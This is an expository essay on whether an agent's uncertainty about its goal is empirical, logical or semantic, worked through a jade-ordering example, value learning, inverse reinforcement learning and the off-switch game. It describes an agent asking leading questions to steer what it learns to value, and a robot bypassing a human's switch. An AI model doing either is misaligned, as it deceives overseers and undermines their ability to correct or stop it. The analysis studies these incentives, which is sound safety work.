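# Whether uncertainty about the meaning of an agent's goal is empirical, logical or semantic

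## What an agent can fail to know about its own goal

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between acts for their consequences, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Agents usually have their goals in words or concepts, and an agent can have such a goal without knowing what would satisfy it. For example, a buyer can want jade but be unable to tell which of two green stones is jade.

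There are three competing accounts of an agent's uncertainty about what its goal means. On the empirical account, the agent has not learned some fact about the world, such as the chemistry of a stone, that would settle what the goal is about. On the logical account, the agent already has every fact it needs but has not yet worked out what follows from them. On the semantic account, whatever gives the goal's words their meaning has left a gap that no further discovery or calculation would fill. The choice between these accounts matters in practice because caution has drawbacks, and its benefits depend on what is missing: a fact, an inference, or a settled meaning.

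### Utility and expected utility

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its entry on that theory, introduces it through a walker who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her decision has three ingredients. There are acts (take the umbrella or leave it), states outside her control (rain or no rain), and outcomes (dry but encumbered, wet, or dry and free). A utility function gives each outcome a number that measures how strongly she prefers it. A probability function gives each state a number between 0 and 1 for how confident she is that it obtains. The expected utility of an act is then a weighted average:

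EU(act) = P(state 1) × U(outcome of the act in state 1) + P(state 2) × U(outcome of the act in state 2) + …

Under the theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and the utilities are 5 for dry but encumbered, 0 for wet and 10 for dry and free. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since she ends up dry and encumbered whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

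The advice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the utilities are 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes keep their order, but the advice changes because leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4. Adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes the advice, but shrinking one gap relative to another can. This matters whenever the choice is between a safe, middling act and a gamble.

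The walker is uncertain only about the weather; she knows exactly how much she minds getting wet. The formula uses probabilities to represent doubt about states, but it has no way to represent doubt about the utility function. Describing outcomes more fully does not help, because most contemporary authors already count as part of an outcome any fact about the agent's situation that matters to her, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes. The utility function still assigns each such outcome one real number. An agent that does not know which outcomes its goal favours must therefore either recast that doubt as doubt about states or go beyond the theory. Much of the disagreement among the three accounts is about whether this recasting is legitimate.

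### Concepts and their referents

A goal concept is the concept that states an agent's goal, such as "jade". Its referent is the thing, kind or property in the world that the concept picks out, in this case some sort of stone. People often use a word competently while knowing very little about its referent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) recounts an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke in which someone overhears the name "Feynman", learns at most that Feynman was a physicist, and asks "Who is Feynman?" The question is about Feynman, even though the speaker knows only his name and perhaps his profession. People can also desire something they know very little about. The same speaker could want to meet Feynman and have no idea whom to look for.

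Here, "reference-fixing rule" means whatever connects a concept to its referent. One candidate is a description in the speaker's mind, which picks out whatever fits it. Another is an act of naming, in which somebody points at a thing and gives it a name that other speakers then adopt.

What a rule picks out usually depends on how the world is. Philosophers make this precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The actual world is the way things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* gives the example of John, whose only pets are two dogs but who might have kept a canary. "John's pets" has the same meaning in the actual world and in a world where he keeps a canary, but it applies to different animals. This constant meaning is called the phrase's intension, a function that takes each possible world to the set of things the phrase applies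 to there.

That function helps identify what an agent doesn't know about its goal. The agent may know the function but not which world is actual. It may know both but still have to work out the function's value for that world. Or the function may have no value for the actual world.

### An order for jade

Jade is a convenient test case because the word really has covered more than one mineral. *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, from the American Museum of Natural History (AMNH), traces the word to the sixteenth century, when Spanish conquistadors came across a stone that Mesoamericans wore as an amulet against colic. They called it *piedra de la yjada*, stone of the loin, and a French misprint turned this into *pierre le jade*. By the mid-seventeenth century the American sources had disappeared. Europeans forgot the stone but kept the name, which they gave to the material of carvings arriving from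 China. The geologist A. G. Werner labelled this material nephrite in 1780. In 1863 the chemist Augustin Damour analysed a somewhat harder Chinese carving, found that it was a different mineral, and called it jadeite. In 1881 he showed that jadeite from Burma was the same mineral as the original Mesoamerican stone.

The mineral first called jade was jadeite, while the traditional Chinese carving stone that later took the name was nephrite. A European who ordered jade in 1850, believing it to be a single mineral, could have argued that the word meant either one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used jade as an example in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) because the word applies to two minerals with the same texture but markedly different chemistry.

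Suppose an agent runs a plant that can synthesise two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Its instructor, who thinks jade is a single mineral, tells it to make jade and nothing else. The agent then learns that people have used "jade" for both minerals. It considers two readings of its goal, that only jadeite counts or that only nephrite does. Its payoff is the number of units it makes of the mineral that counts, minus any deduction for finding out which one that is.

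| Act | Payoff if only jadeite counts | Payoff if only nephrite counts |
|---|---|---|
| Make only jadeite | 10 | 0 |
| Make only nephrite | 0 | 10 |
| Split the plant, six units of each | 6 | 6 |
| Find out first, then make the right mineral | 9 | 9 |

The example simplifies real usage in two ways. Gemologists now apply "jade" to both minerals and, according to GIA's *Jade Description*, under certain conditions to a third, green omphacite. More importantly, on the ordinary modern reading either mineral would fill the order, so the agent would have little to worry about and would split the plant and collect twelve units. The example rules out that reading by stipulating that the instructor asked for one mineral.

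The third row has sixes because we assume that the first few units of either mineral are the easiest to produce, so a split plant makes twelve units in total while a plant devoted to one mineral makes ten. If it made only five of each, splitting would do no better than the average of 10 and 0. Finding out first beats splitting in both columns, so the agent has a reason to split only if it cannot find out, or if finding out would mean losing more than four units of production.

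### Four ways of hedging

An agent that is unsure of its goal can hedge, which means acting to limit the loss if its reading of the goal is wrong. It can do this by compromising, investigating, asking or deferring. The term is already used in the debate over what to do when one is unsure which moral theory is true, as in Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk: A Moderate Defense of Hedging*.

An agent compromises when it chooses an act that does fairly well on every candidate reading of its goal but best on none. Splitting the plant is such an act. A standard case from ethics makes this kind of choice look sensible. A hundred miners are all in one of two shafts, and floodwater is rising. If a rescuer blocks the right shaft, everyone survives. If the rescuer blocks the wrong one, everyone drowns, and if the rescuer blocks neither, ten drown. When the rescuer has no idea where the miners are,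 the usual verdict is to block neither, even though blocking one of the shafts is certain to be better. At even odds, blocking a shaft means fifty expected deaths instead of ten.

An agent investigates when it seeks the missing information, for instance by testing a stone or finishing a calculation. Unlike an agent that compromises, it ends up making only one mineral, and it has a reason for choosing that one. The fourth row of the table might still look like another compromise, since 9 is not the best payoff in either column.

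Asking means putting the question to someone else, usually the instructor, and deciding based on the reply. The fourth row also covers this, provided that the reply is reliable and the agent loses one unit by waiting for it. The person asked may report something that was true before the agent asked, as in "I meant the kind in my desk drawer", or may settle the question only by answering it, as in "Oh, let's say nephrite".

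An agent defers when it hands over the decision or leaves somebody else able to overrule it. Unlike asking, deferring gives up the choice, and the agent may never learn why the other party chose as they did. The table has no row for deferring because the payoff would depend on what the other party knows and wants.

### Three versions of the agent's ignorance

The table does not show why the agent does not know which column it is in. There are three possible reasons.

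In the sample version, the instructor took a green stone from a drawer and said that jade was whatever that stone was. The agent understands the order and the rule that "jade" refers to the mineral in the sample. But nobody has assayed the stone, and the mineral is jadeite in some of the possible worlds that fit the agent's evidence and nephrite in others. Looking at the stone won't help much, since both minerals come in many shades of green. An assay would reveal which kind of world the agent is in, but it would reduce production by one unit.

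In the program version, the instructor gives the agent a computer program instead of a sample and tells it to make whichever mineral the program outputs. Suppose the program computes a very distant digit of pi, then prints "jadeite" if the digit is even and "nephrite" if it is odd. The agent has the program's complete text and has nothing left to discover about stones or the instructor. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would know the answer on reading the instruction, but this agent must spend one unit's worth of resources to run the program to the end. Because the output follows from the text, the program prints the same word in every possible world. The agent therefore does not need to learn more about which world is actual, as it would from an assay.

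In the open version, the agent has tested the composition of every stone that the instructor ever called jade, and it has a full record of how the instructor, and everyone from whom the instructor learned the word, used it. Half the stones are jadeite and half are nephrite. Nobody in the record noticed the difference, and nobody was disposed to favour one mineral on hearing of it. The agent has no calculations left to do. Taken together, the facts favour neither mineral. Philosophers call this condition indeterminacy, meaning that no fact settles whether the concept applies. The nines in the fourth row of the table are what the agent would get by finding out the answer, but it is hard to say what finding out would involve.

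Should the agent choose differently in the three versions, and if so, why?

One line of thought is that the difference between the versions should not matter. The payoffs are the same in each, and in each the agent has no more reason to favour one column than the other. If it represents this by giving each column a probability of one half, the expected utility formula treats the versions alike, at least for the first three rows, because the calculation does not depend on what the probabilities are about.

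However, the versions differ in what would count as a mistake. If the agent fills a warehouse with jadeite in the sample version, an assay of the stone in the drawer could later prove that the whole stock was a mistake. In the open version, no later finding could prove this, so it is unclear what loss a split plant would limit. The program version is like the sample version in that there is a right answer and the agent has a way to find it. But the agent's doubt comes from the limits of its own reasoning, so an ideal reasoner in its place would have nothing to hedge against.

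The same question arises in ontology identification, which a technical tutorial describes as the problem of loading a goal into an advanced agent whose representation of the world is likely to change in unforeseen ways. The tutorial's example is a program meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. When the agent replaces its old set of objects and properties with a new one, several things in the new set may be candidates for what the goal was about. Whether the agent should then investigate, ask, compromise or simply pick one depends on whether its uncertainty is empirical, logical or semantic.

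## Treating the referent as an unknown fact about the world

The empirical account treats all uncertainty about a goal like the uncertainty in the sample version of the jade order, where the agent lacks only a fact about the stone in the instructor's drawer. The account needs no new theory of choice, because expected utility theory already handles uncertainty about which possible world is actual.

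### From candidate goals to a choice

A Bayesian agent starts by listing the utility functions that might be correct. For the jade order, these are U_J, which counts units of jadeite, and U_N, which counts units of nephrite. The agent then gives each candidate a probability in each possible world. In the sample version these probabilities are all 0 or 1, because U_J is correct in every world where the drawer holds jadeite and U_N is correct in every world where it holds nephrite. If U_J were only 70 per cent likely in a fully described world, the agent's doubt would be about something other than the world. The agent's overall credence in U_J, p, is the average of U_J's probabilities across the possible worlds, weighted by how likely each world is.

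The agent updates on evidence by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if U_J is correct than if U_N is. Suppose p is 0.5, and a scratch test reads "hard" on 80 per cent of jadeite stones and 20 per cent of nephrite stones. A reading of "hard" multiplies the odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1, so p rises to 0.8.

The last step is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, averaging over the candidates:

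EU(act) = p × U_J(act) + (1 − p) × U_N(act)

With the payoffs in the jade table, making only jadeite has an expected utility of 10p, making only nephrite has 10(1 − p), and splitting the plant between them has 6 whatever p is. If the agent cannot find out which mineral counts, splitting is best when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that has seen the scratch test read "hard" expects a utility of 8 from making only jadeite, so it should stop splitting.

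### What finding out is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected utility from learning something before acting. At p = 0.5, a perfectly reliable assay is worth 4, the difference between 10 and the 6 from a split plant. The value stays at 4 as long as splitting is the best alternative, then falls as the agent becomes more certain. It is 2 at p = 0.8 and 1 at p = 0.9, where it equals the assay's cost in the table.

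Unreliable evidence is worth less, and sometimes nothing. The scratch test is right 80 per cent of the time, so an agent that starts at p = 0.5 will expect 8 after either reading, 2 more than it would get by splitting. If the test were right only 60 per cent of the time, the agent would expect 6, which it could get by splitting without a test. A good compromise option makes inquiry less urgent. If splitting were impossible, the same weak test would be worth one unit, because the agent would otherwise expect 5.

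The same calculation applies to asking the instructor instead of running the assay, and part of the case for deferring to people rests on similar arithmetic. The general result behind it comes from I. J. Good (1967). As *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) summarises it, free information cannot lower an agent's expected utility, provided that the agent's choice does not alter the probabilities of the states.

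London and Mohseni prove a similar theorem for an agent that reflects on its own values. Suppose an agent values "make a green carving" at 6. It expects that reflection would divide this act into two versions, one worth 8 and the other worth 4, but it can't yet tell which is which. After reflecting, it can choose the version worth 8 instead of accepting the average. The theorem says that if the agent's present valuation of an act equals its expectation of its later valuation, and the agent is uncertain what reflection will reveal, then reflection has strictly positive expected value, not counting the time and effort spent reflecting.

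London and Mohseni distinguish refining one's values from learning facts. They point out that extra information can hurt a player in a strategic game, whereas in their model players turn a zero-sum conflict into a mutual gain when both refine their values. Their result still fits the empirical account more closely than this contrast suggests, because they model the outcome of reflection as a random draw to which the agent assigns probabilities. This assumes that there is always some valuation for reflection to arrive at, which is in doubt in the open version of the jade order.

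### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, turned this way of reasoning into a design for an artificial agent. As the LessWrong article *Value learning* recounts, he was looking for an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises a reward signal that can come apart from what its designers value. Dewey's agent has a pool of utility functions instead of one, along with a rule that gives each of them a probability in light of the agent's interaction history, the full record of what it has observed and done. In slightly simplified notation, the agent takes the act *a* that maximises

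Σ_h P(h | past, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

Here *h* ranges over the complete histories that might follow. P(h | past, a) is the probability that a history comes about if the agent takes the act, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function given that history. The inner sum is the average score of a history across the candidate goals, weighted by P(U | h). *Value learners & wireheading*, a later discussion of the design, explains that the agent judges each possible future by the beliefs about value it would hold if that future came about.

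This gives the agent a reason to investigate without a separate instruction to be curious. If it assays the stone, there are two possible histories, each with probability one half. In one, the assay shows jadeite and the agent makes nine units of it. P(U_J | h) is 1 by the end of that history, so the history scores 9. The nephrite history also scores 9, so assaying has an expected score of 9. If the agent instead splits the plant between jadeite and nephrite without assaying the stone, both candidates keep a probability of one half and the history scores 6.

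However, the agent's own acts help determine the history, so it may be able to influence what it later counts as valuable. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studied the incentive this creates for an agent to manipulate its own learning. Suppose, leaving splitting aside, that the plant can make 14 units of nephrite but only 10 of jadeite, and that a careless designer's rule for P(U | h) puts all the weight on whatever the instructor last said. An honest question is equally likely to get either answer, so it has an expected utility of 12. A leading question that always gets the answer "nephrite" has an expected utility of 14, so the agent will ask that one.

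The designer can prevent this by having the agent treat the reply as evidence of what the instructor already meant. An answer that was certain in advance gives no evidence, so p stays at 0.5. Making 14 units of nephrite after the leading question is then worth only 7, and the honest question is better. In general, the average of P(U | h) over all the histories that an act might lead to must equal the agent's present probability for U, whichever act it takes. But this only makes sense if the instructor already meant something. When an instructor settles the matter by answering, as in "Oh, let's say nephrite", there was no earlier fact for the agent to learn.

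### Meta-utility functions and the sealed coin

A meta-utility function specifies which utility function is correct in each possible world. The term comes from Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, which despite its title covers any agent with an uncertain utility function. In its example, eating cake is worth 8 euros in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 euros in worlds where he did not. An agent that is 90 per cent sure Oswald did it values the cake at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2 euros.

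According to Arbital, such an agent will want to look into political history, though strictly this is true only if the answer might change what it eats. If the choice is between cake and nothing, it eats the cake either way, so the research has no value to it. If there is also a bun worth 9 euros in every world, the agent takes the bun when it can't do further research. If it could learn the truth about the assassination for free, it would take the bun 90 per cent of the time and the cake 10 per cent of the time, for an average of 9.1 euros, so the truth is worth 10 cents to it.

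The example is deliberately silly, but it shows how little the empirical account adds to ordinary utility theory. If we describe the outcomes as "cake in a world where Oswald did it" and "cake in a world where he didn't", the 8 and the 10 are the utilities of two different outcomes. A meta-utility function is then an ordinary utility function over more finely described outcomes, and an agent that has one is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. We can treat doubt about the goal as doubt about the world here because the rule linking the two is part of the agent's goal from the start.

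Arbital's other example marks a limit. Somebody flips a fair quantum coin inside a sealed box and then destroys the coin with explosives. The correct utility function is U₁ if the coin came up heads and U₂ if it came up tails. An agent that thinks it can never find out which will behave from then on as if it had one constant, certain utility function:

U = 0.5 × U₁ + 0.5 × U₂

Suppose the same thing happens to the stone in the instructor's drawer before anyone assays it. The agent's credence then stays at one half permanently, so each unit of jadeite or nephrite is worth half a point to it. A plant that makes only one mineral produces ten units and scores 5, while a plant that makes both produces twelve units in total and scores 6. An agent that had never doubted its goal and valued both minerals equally would run the plant the same way, so an observer couldn't tell which of the two agents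 was hedging.

Arbital concludes that uncertainty about a utility function must be resolvable by some conceivable observation if it is to function as uncertainty. With the stone gone, there is still a fact about what was in the drawer, but the agent cannot use it, so it has no reason to investigate, ask, or delay production in the hope of learning more. The agent still compromises by splitting the plant, although "compromise" is now a slightly odd name for this, because the split is simply what the averaged goal favours most.

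### Somebody has to choose the likelihoods

Bayes' rule takes the likelihoods as given. In the scratch test they came from mineralogy, and a sceptic could check them by scratching stones of known composition. It is much harder to calibrate a test for what somebody's words refer to, because that would require goals whose referents people already knew by some other means.

Suppose the instructor walks past a nephrite carving and says "nice jade". One designer believes that people mostly apply a word to the thing they mean by it, and so gives the remark a probability of 0.9 if "jade" means nephrite and 0.1 if it means jadeite. The remark then lowers p from 0.5 to 0.1, and the agent makes only nephrite. Another designer believes that the instructor calls anything green "jade", and so gives the remark the same probability on either reading. In that case p stays at 0.5, and the agent splits the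 plant between the two minerals. The designers agree about everything the instructor did but disagree about what connects the word to a mineral, so each has put a different reference-fixing rule into the agent's prior.

Extra data will not always make up for a poor choice of likelihoods. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two worlds would produce any given archive of observations with the same probability, however long the archive is, but the best act is different in each. Any procedure that chooses an act from the archive alone must choose each act with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of the two acts add up to at most 1, so in at least one of the worlds the procedure chooses the best act no more than half the time.

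A record of an instructor buying green stones from photographs would be an archive of this sort if the two minerals looked alike in the photographs and the instructor never commented on the stones that arrived. The proof assumes that the agent only watches. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* points out that an agent can tell the two worlds apart using reliable statements of preference, interventions, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible. For example, the agent could send the instructor one labelled stone of each mineral and see which one the instructor returns.

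### Whether behaviour can identify a goal

Most attempts to learn goals in practice start from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that do this, one in economics and one in machine learning. In both, researchers observe a series of choices and look for a reward function, which assigns utility to single steps, that would make those choices sensible. The method can work at scale. In one study the paper describes, researchers inferred a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Yet Rawat and Rust count identification among the basic problems still facing both fields, because more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour.

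Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that someone who only wants to imitate a person can use the wrong reward function as long as the imitation is good, but someone who wants to know what the person is really after needs the right one. They also separate two sources of error. The first is that several reward functions may fit the behaviour equally well, even when the observer has the right model of how people act on what they want. The second is that the observer will never have quite the right model, because building a complete one would mean answering many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science.

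The most pessimistic result concerns an observer who has to infer the goal and the model of behaviour together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. (This p is unrelated to the credence p in the jade example.) The person's policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, is p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so that missing data is not an issue.

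Even then, any reward function fits the person's conduct. For any policy and any reward function R, a planner that ignores its input and always produces that policy would produce it from R. An instructor who keeps every piece of jadeite and throws out every piece of nephrite may want jadeite and be good at getting it, or may want nephrite and always do the opposite of what would help. In Bayesian terms, the probability of the conduct given a goal is a sum over all the planners the person might have, so it is undefined without a prior over planners.

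Cautious action does not remove the risk if every reward function remains possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most it could have earned. For any policy the observer follows, the regret on some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret. Splitting the jade plant has a regret of 4 on either reading, which is less than half the worst case of 10. This is possible only because the instructor's order has narrowed the candidate reward functions to two.

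When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would generate the planner and reward function together. Some useless explanations are very short by this measure, such as that the person wants nothing and just follows the policy, or wants only to do whatever the policy prescribes. Programs for these need little beyond the policy itself. The explanation that people would find reasonable has to contain much more, such as which of the person's habits are biases and how strong each one is, so Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer.

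This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The reasonable explanation is surely complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that produces it might well work through something like wants and plans. The useless explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain that program and add to it. The argument may also prove too much. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty initial state and a law that lists every event in order, yet few people take this as a reason to give up on simplicity in physics. A fair reply is that a physicist who only wants predictions can tolerate some arbitrariness in where laws stop and initial conditions begin, whereas someone who means to act on a person's goals needs to know which part of the explanation is the goal.

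Their argument about opposites is harder to answer. If a planner p and a reward function R together explain an agent's behaviour, then so do the reversed planner and −R, and describing the reversed pair takes only a few extra symbols. Suppose it takes three extra bits, and the observer's prior halves with each extra bit. The observer then assigns probability 8/9 to the true goal and 1/9 to its opposite. Observing more behaviour can't change these probabilities, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. As with the sealed coin, the observer therefore acts on the average of the two goals, 8/9 × R − 1/9 × R = 7/9 × R. If maximizing this average is its only concern, it behaves as it would if it were certain of R. If the two goals were equally likely, the average would be zero and the observer would have no reason to do anything.

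Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational and which goals are likely, and that observation alone cannot supply them. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want. Assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by chance would be enough to rule out the reversed planner. Relying on what people say about their goals is another such assumption. Speech is part of behaviour, so the observer already has all of it but must still decide when to believe it.

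Later work gives a better idea of how strong the assumptions must be. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still learning what to do. If the observer assumes only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average shortfall shrinks towards zero, the observer can infer the learner's favourite act in each situation but nothing general about how it ranks the rest. A stronger assumption, that the learner chooses each act with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, lets the observer estimate the whole reward function within known error bounds. But the paper adds that no person fits this description perfectly, since it would require a flawless estimate of every act's value. This matters for hedging because the case for splitting the plant depends on how bad nephrite would be, which an agent can't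 work out just from knowing that an instructor likes jadeite best.

The identification results apply to an agent whose only evidence is behaviour, so they do not refute the empirical account. Facts about a person's brain or the history of their words might still determine the goal when behaviour does not. The results do show that "unknown fact" has to mean more than "fact about what people would do". If a goal remained ambiguous even after the agent knew every fact, then on the empirical account the agent would have nothing left to be uncertain about.

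### Values that nobody has displayed

People's behaviour also reveals only some of their values. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had a chance to show it. He uses the term "value generalization problem" for predicting such values from the few that people do reveal. Statistics will solve some of this problem, as when Spotify predicts that a listener will enjoy an unfamiliar band, but they are much less useful for situations peculiar to one person or that have never arisen, such as a new kind of catastrophe.

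His proposal is to infer values from other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values health. Similarly, in his worked example, Miriam values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. In his formula, the value of an outcome is what it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes. Suppose avoiding the flu is worth 100 to Miriam, and she believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 30 to 10 per cent. Vaccination is then worth 20 to her, even if she gets nothing else from it. An observer can also reason backwards, from her flu shot to her wish to stay healthy.

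In the jade case, the instructor's reason for placing the order could help an agent that has run out of samples. If the instructor wants the jade for a customer who accepts only jadeite, that favours reading "jade" as jadeite, even if every stone the instructor ever called "jade" was equally likely to be jadeite or nephrite. The reason for an order is a different kind of evidence from a record of how someone used a word, and a sensible prior should allow for it.

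However, de Font-Reaulx's proposal does not avoid the objection from Armstrong and Mindermann, who say an observer needs normative assumptions. He makes one by assuming that people's values are related as means and ends. The assumption is plausible, but he leaves open what an agent should do when a person's beliefs are false. One of his examples is a smoker who values smoking only because they wrongly think it harmless. An instructor who wants nephrite because they wrongly think the customer will accept it presents the same difficulty. The agent could know every relevant fact about this instructor and still have to decide whether the goal was nephrite or whatever would satisfy the customer.

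### Putting the candidates on one scale

The expected utility formula adds values from different utility functions, which makes sense only if they are in the same units. Doubling every value in a utility function doesn't change how it ranks actions, so nothing within U_J or U_N determines how much a unit on one scale is worth on the other. *An attempt at preference uncertainty using VNM*, a LessWrong post, explains that each candidate utility function needs a weight that converts it to a common scale. (VNM stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms are a standard foundation for expected utility.) Adding a constant to every value of one candidate still doesn't affect what the agent should do. The agent can choose one weight arbitrarily, but all the others affect which action is best.

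The jade table implicitly gave both minerals a weight of 1, since a unit of the right mineral counted the same whichever mineral that was. Suppose instead that the agent is unsure of the weights. It thinks a unit of nephrite, if nephrite is the right mineral, is equally likely to matter twice as much or half as much as a unit of jadeite would if jadeite were. As a comment under the post shows, if the agent averages over these two possibilities, whichever mineral's weight is fixed at 1 comes out as less important. If jadeite's weight is fixed at 1, nephrite's weight is 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25. If nephrite's weight is fixed at 1, jadeite's weight averages 1.25 by the same reasoning.

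This can change what the agent does. Take p = 0.6, where splitting the plant and making only jadeite were tied at 6.

| Act | Expected utility with jadeite's weight fixed at 1 | Expected utility with nephrite's weight fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Make only jadeite | 6 | 7.5 |
| Make only nephrite | 5 | 4 |
| Split the plant, six units of each | 6.6 | 6.9 |

The agent should split the plant if it measures in jadeite, but make only jadeite if it measures in nephrite. Its beliefs about the drawer and the ratio of the weights are the same in both columns.

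Another commenter suggested a geometric mean, which would make both weights 1, because the square root of 2 × 0.5 is 1. A third objected that nobody had explained why that was the right average to use. *An attempt at preference uncertainty using VNM* is just as critical of formulas that fix the weights automatically, for example by giving every candidate the same variance. Any such formula commits the agent to trade-offs between its candidates that it may reject once it sees them. The post argues that the weights express further preferences and that the agent has to think about them.

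In *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), the philosopher Jennifer Carr instead proposes representing value de dicto, as "whatever is valuable". A de dicto want is about whatever fits a description, as when someone wants the best candidate to get the job, whoever that is, while a de re want is about a particular thing. On Carr's proposal, the agent has one value function and is uncertain how much of that value things have, so it doesn't have to build a common scale out of several separate ones.

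On a de dicto scale, the seemingly arbitrary choice of units in the jade case becomes a question about what the agent believes. "Nephrite matters twice as much or half as much" gives only a ratio. In one column of the table, jadeite's value is certain and nephrite's is in doubt, and in the other the reverse is true. These are different beliefs about how valuable each mineral would be, which is why they support different acts. An agent that thought the two weights always summed to 2 would hold a third belief. Its weights would be 2/3 and 4/3, or 4/3 and 2/3, so each would average 1 and the tie would return.

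The agent still needs an answer to that question. If it has never considered how much nephrite would matter compared with jadeite, describing its goal de dicto will not supply the missing credences. The original jade order avoids this problem because the instructor wanted units of jade, whatever jade was, and each unit counted as one on either reading. An agent choosing between candidate goals that share no such description, such as making jade and protecting the mountain it comes from, would need another way to compare their value.

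## When uncertainty about the goal leads an agent to defer

An agent that is unsure of its goal may be working for someone who is sure of it. The agent may then do better by letting that person decide than by acting on its own best guess, even if it is more capable than that person. This argument relies only on expected utility theory, and researchers have used it to study when an artificial agent would let people switch it off.

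### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) presents the argument as a game between a robot and a human. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility. It is considering an action but does not know the action's utility, U, which may be positive or negative. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

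Suppose the human knows U and chooses rationally. She allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it if U is negative, so deferring yields whichever is greater, U or 0. We can write this as max(U, 0). The robot has to compare averages, since it does not know U. Without the human it can get the better of E[U], the expected utility of acting, and 0. By deferring it gets the expectation of max(U, 0), and

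E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Whatever the value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0.

The difference between the two sides is what the robot gains by deferring. If E[U] is positive, the robot would otherwise act, so the gain is the probability that U is negative multiplied by the average loss in those cases. The human would prevent these losses. If E[U] is negative, the robot would otherwise switch itself off, so the gain is the probability that U is positive multiplied by the average benefit in those cases. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

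*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-invented the off-switch game. Rob, a robot assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, so booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice will approve with probability 0.6, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average. Deferring therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

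The gain of 8 shrinks if Rob knows more about what Alice wants. The table keeps the average at 10 and narrows the range.

| Range of possible utilities | Book at once | Defer to Alice | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| −2 to 22 | 10 | 10.08 | 0.08 |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, Rob is still unsure how much Alice would like the hotel but is sure she would not dislike it, so her veto has no value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a normal distribution, which always leaves some chance of a negative U, so the gain is never zero, but it tends to zero as the standard deviation does.

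A designer might respond by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy reading of the human's preference. The extra doubt strengthened the incentive to defer, but the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the Bayesian posterior. Excess doubt reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

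The human's choice must also depend on U. If lightning were as likely to strike the robot when the action was good as when it was bad, waiting for it would be worth only a fraction of U, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Unlike the agent with the sealed coin, the robot can learn more about its goal, because a human reaching for the switch is evidence about U.

### When the human can be wrong

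Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has good information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler does not, so showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

They derive a formula for cases in between. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then

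gain from deferring = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

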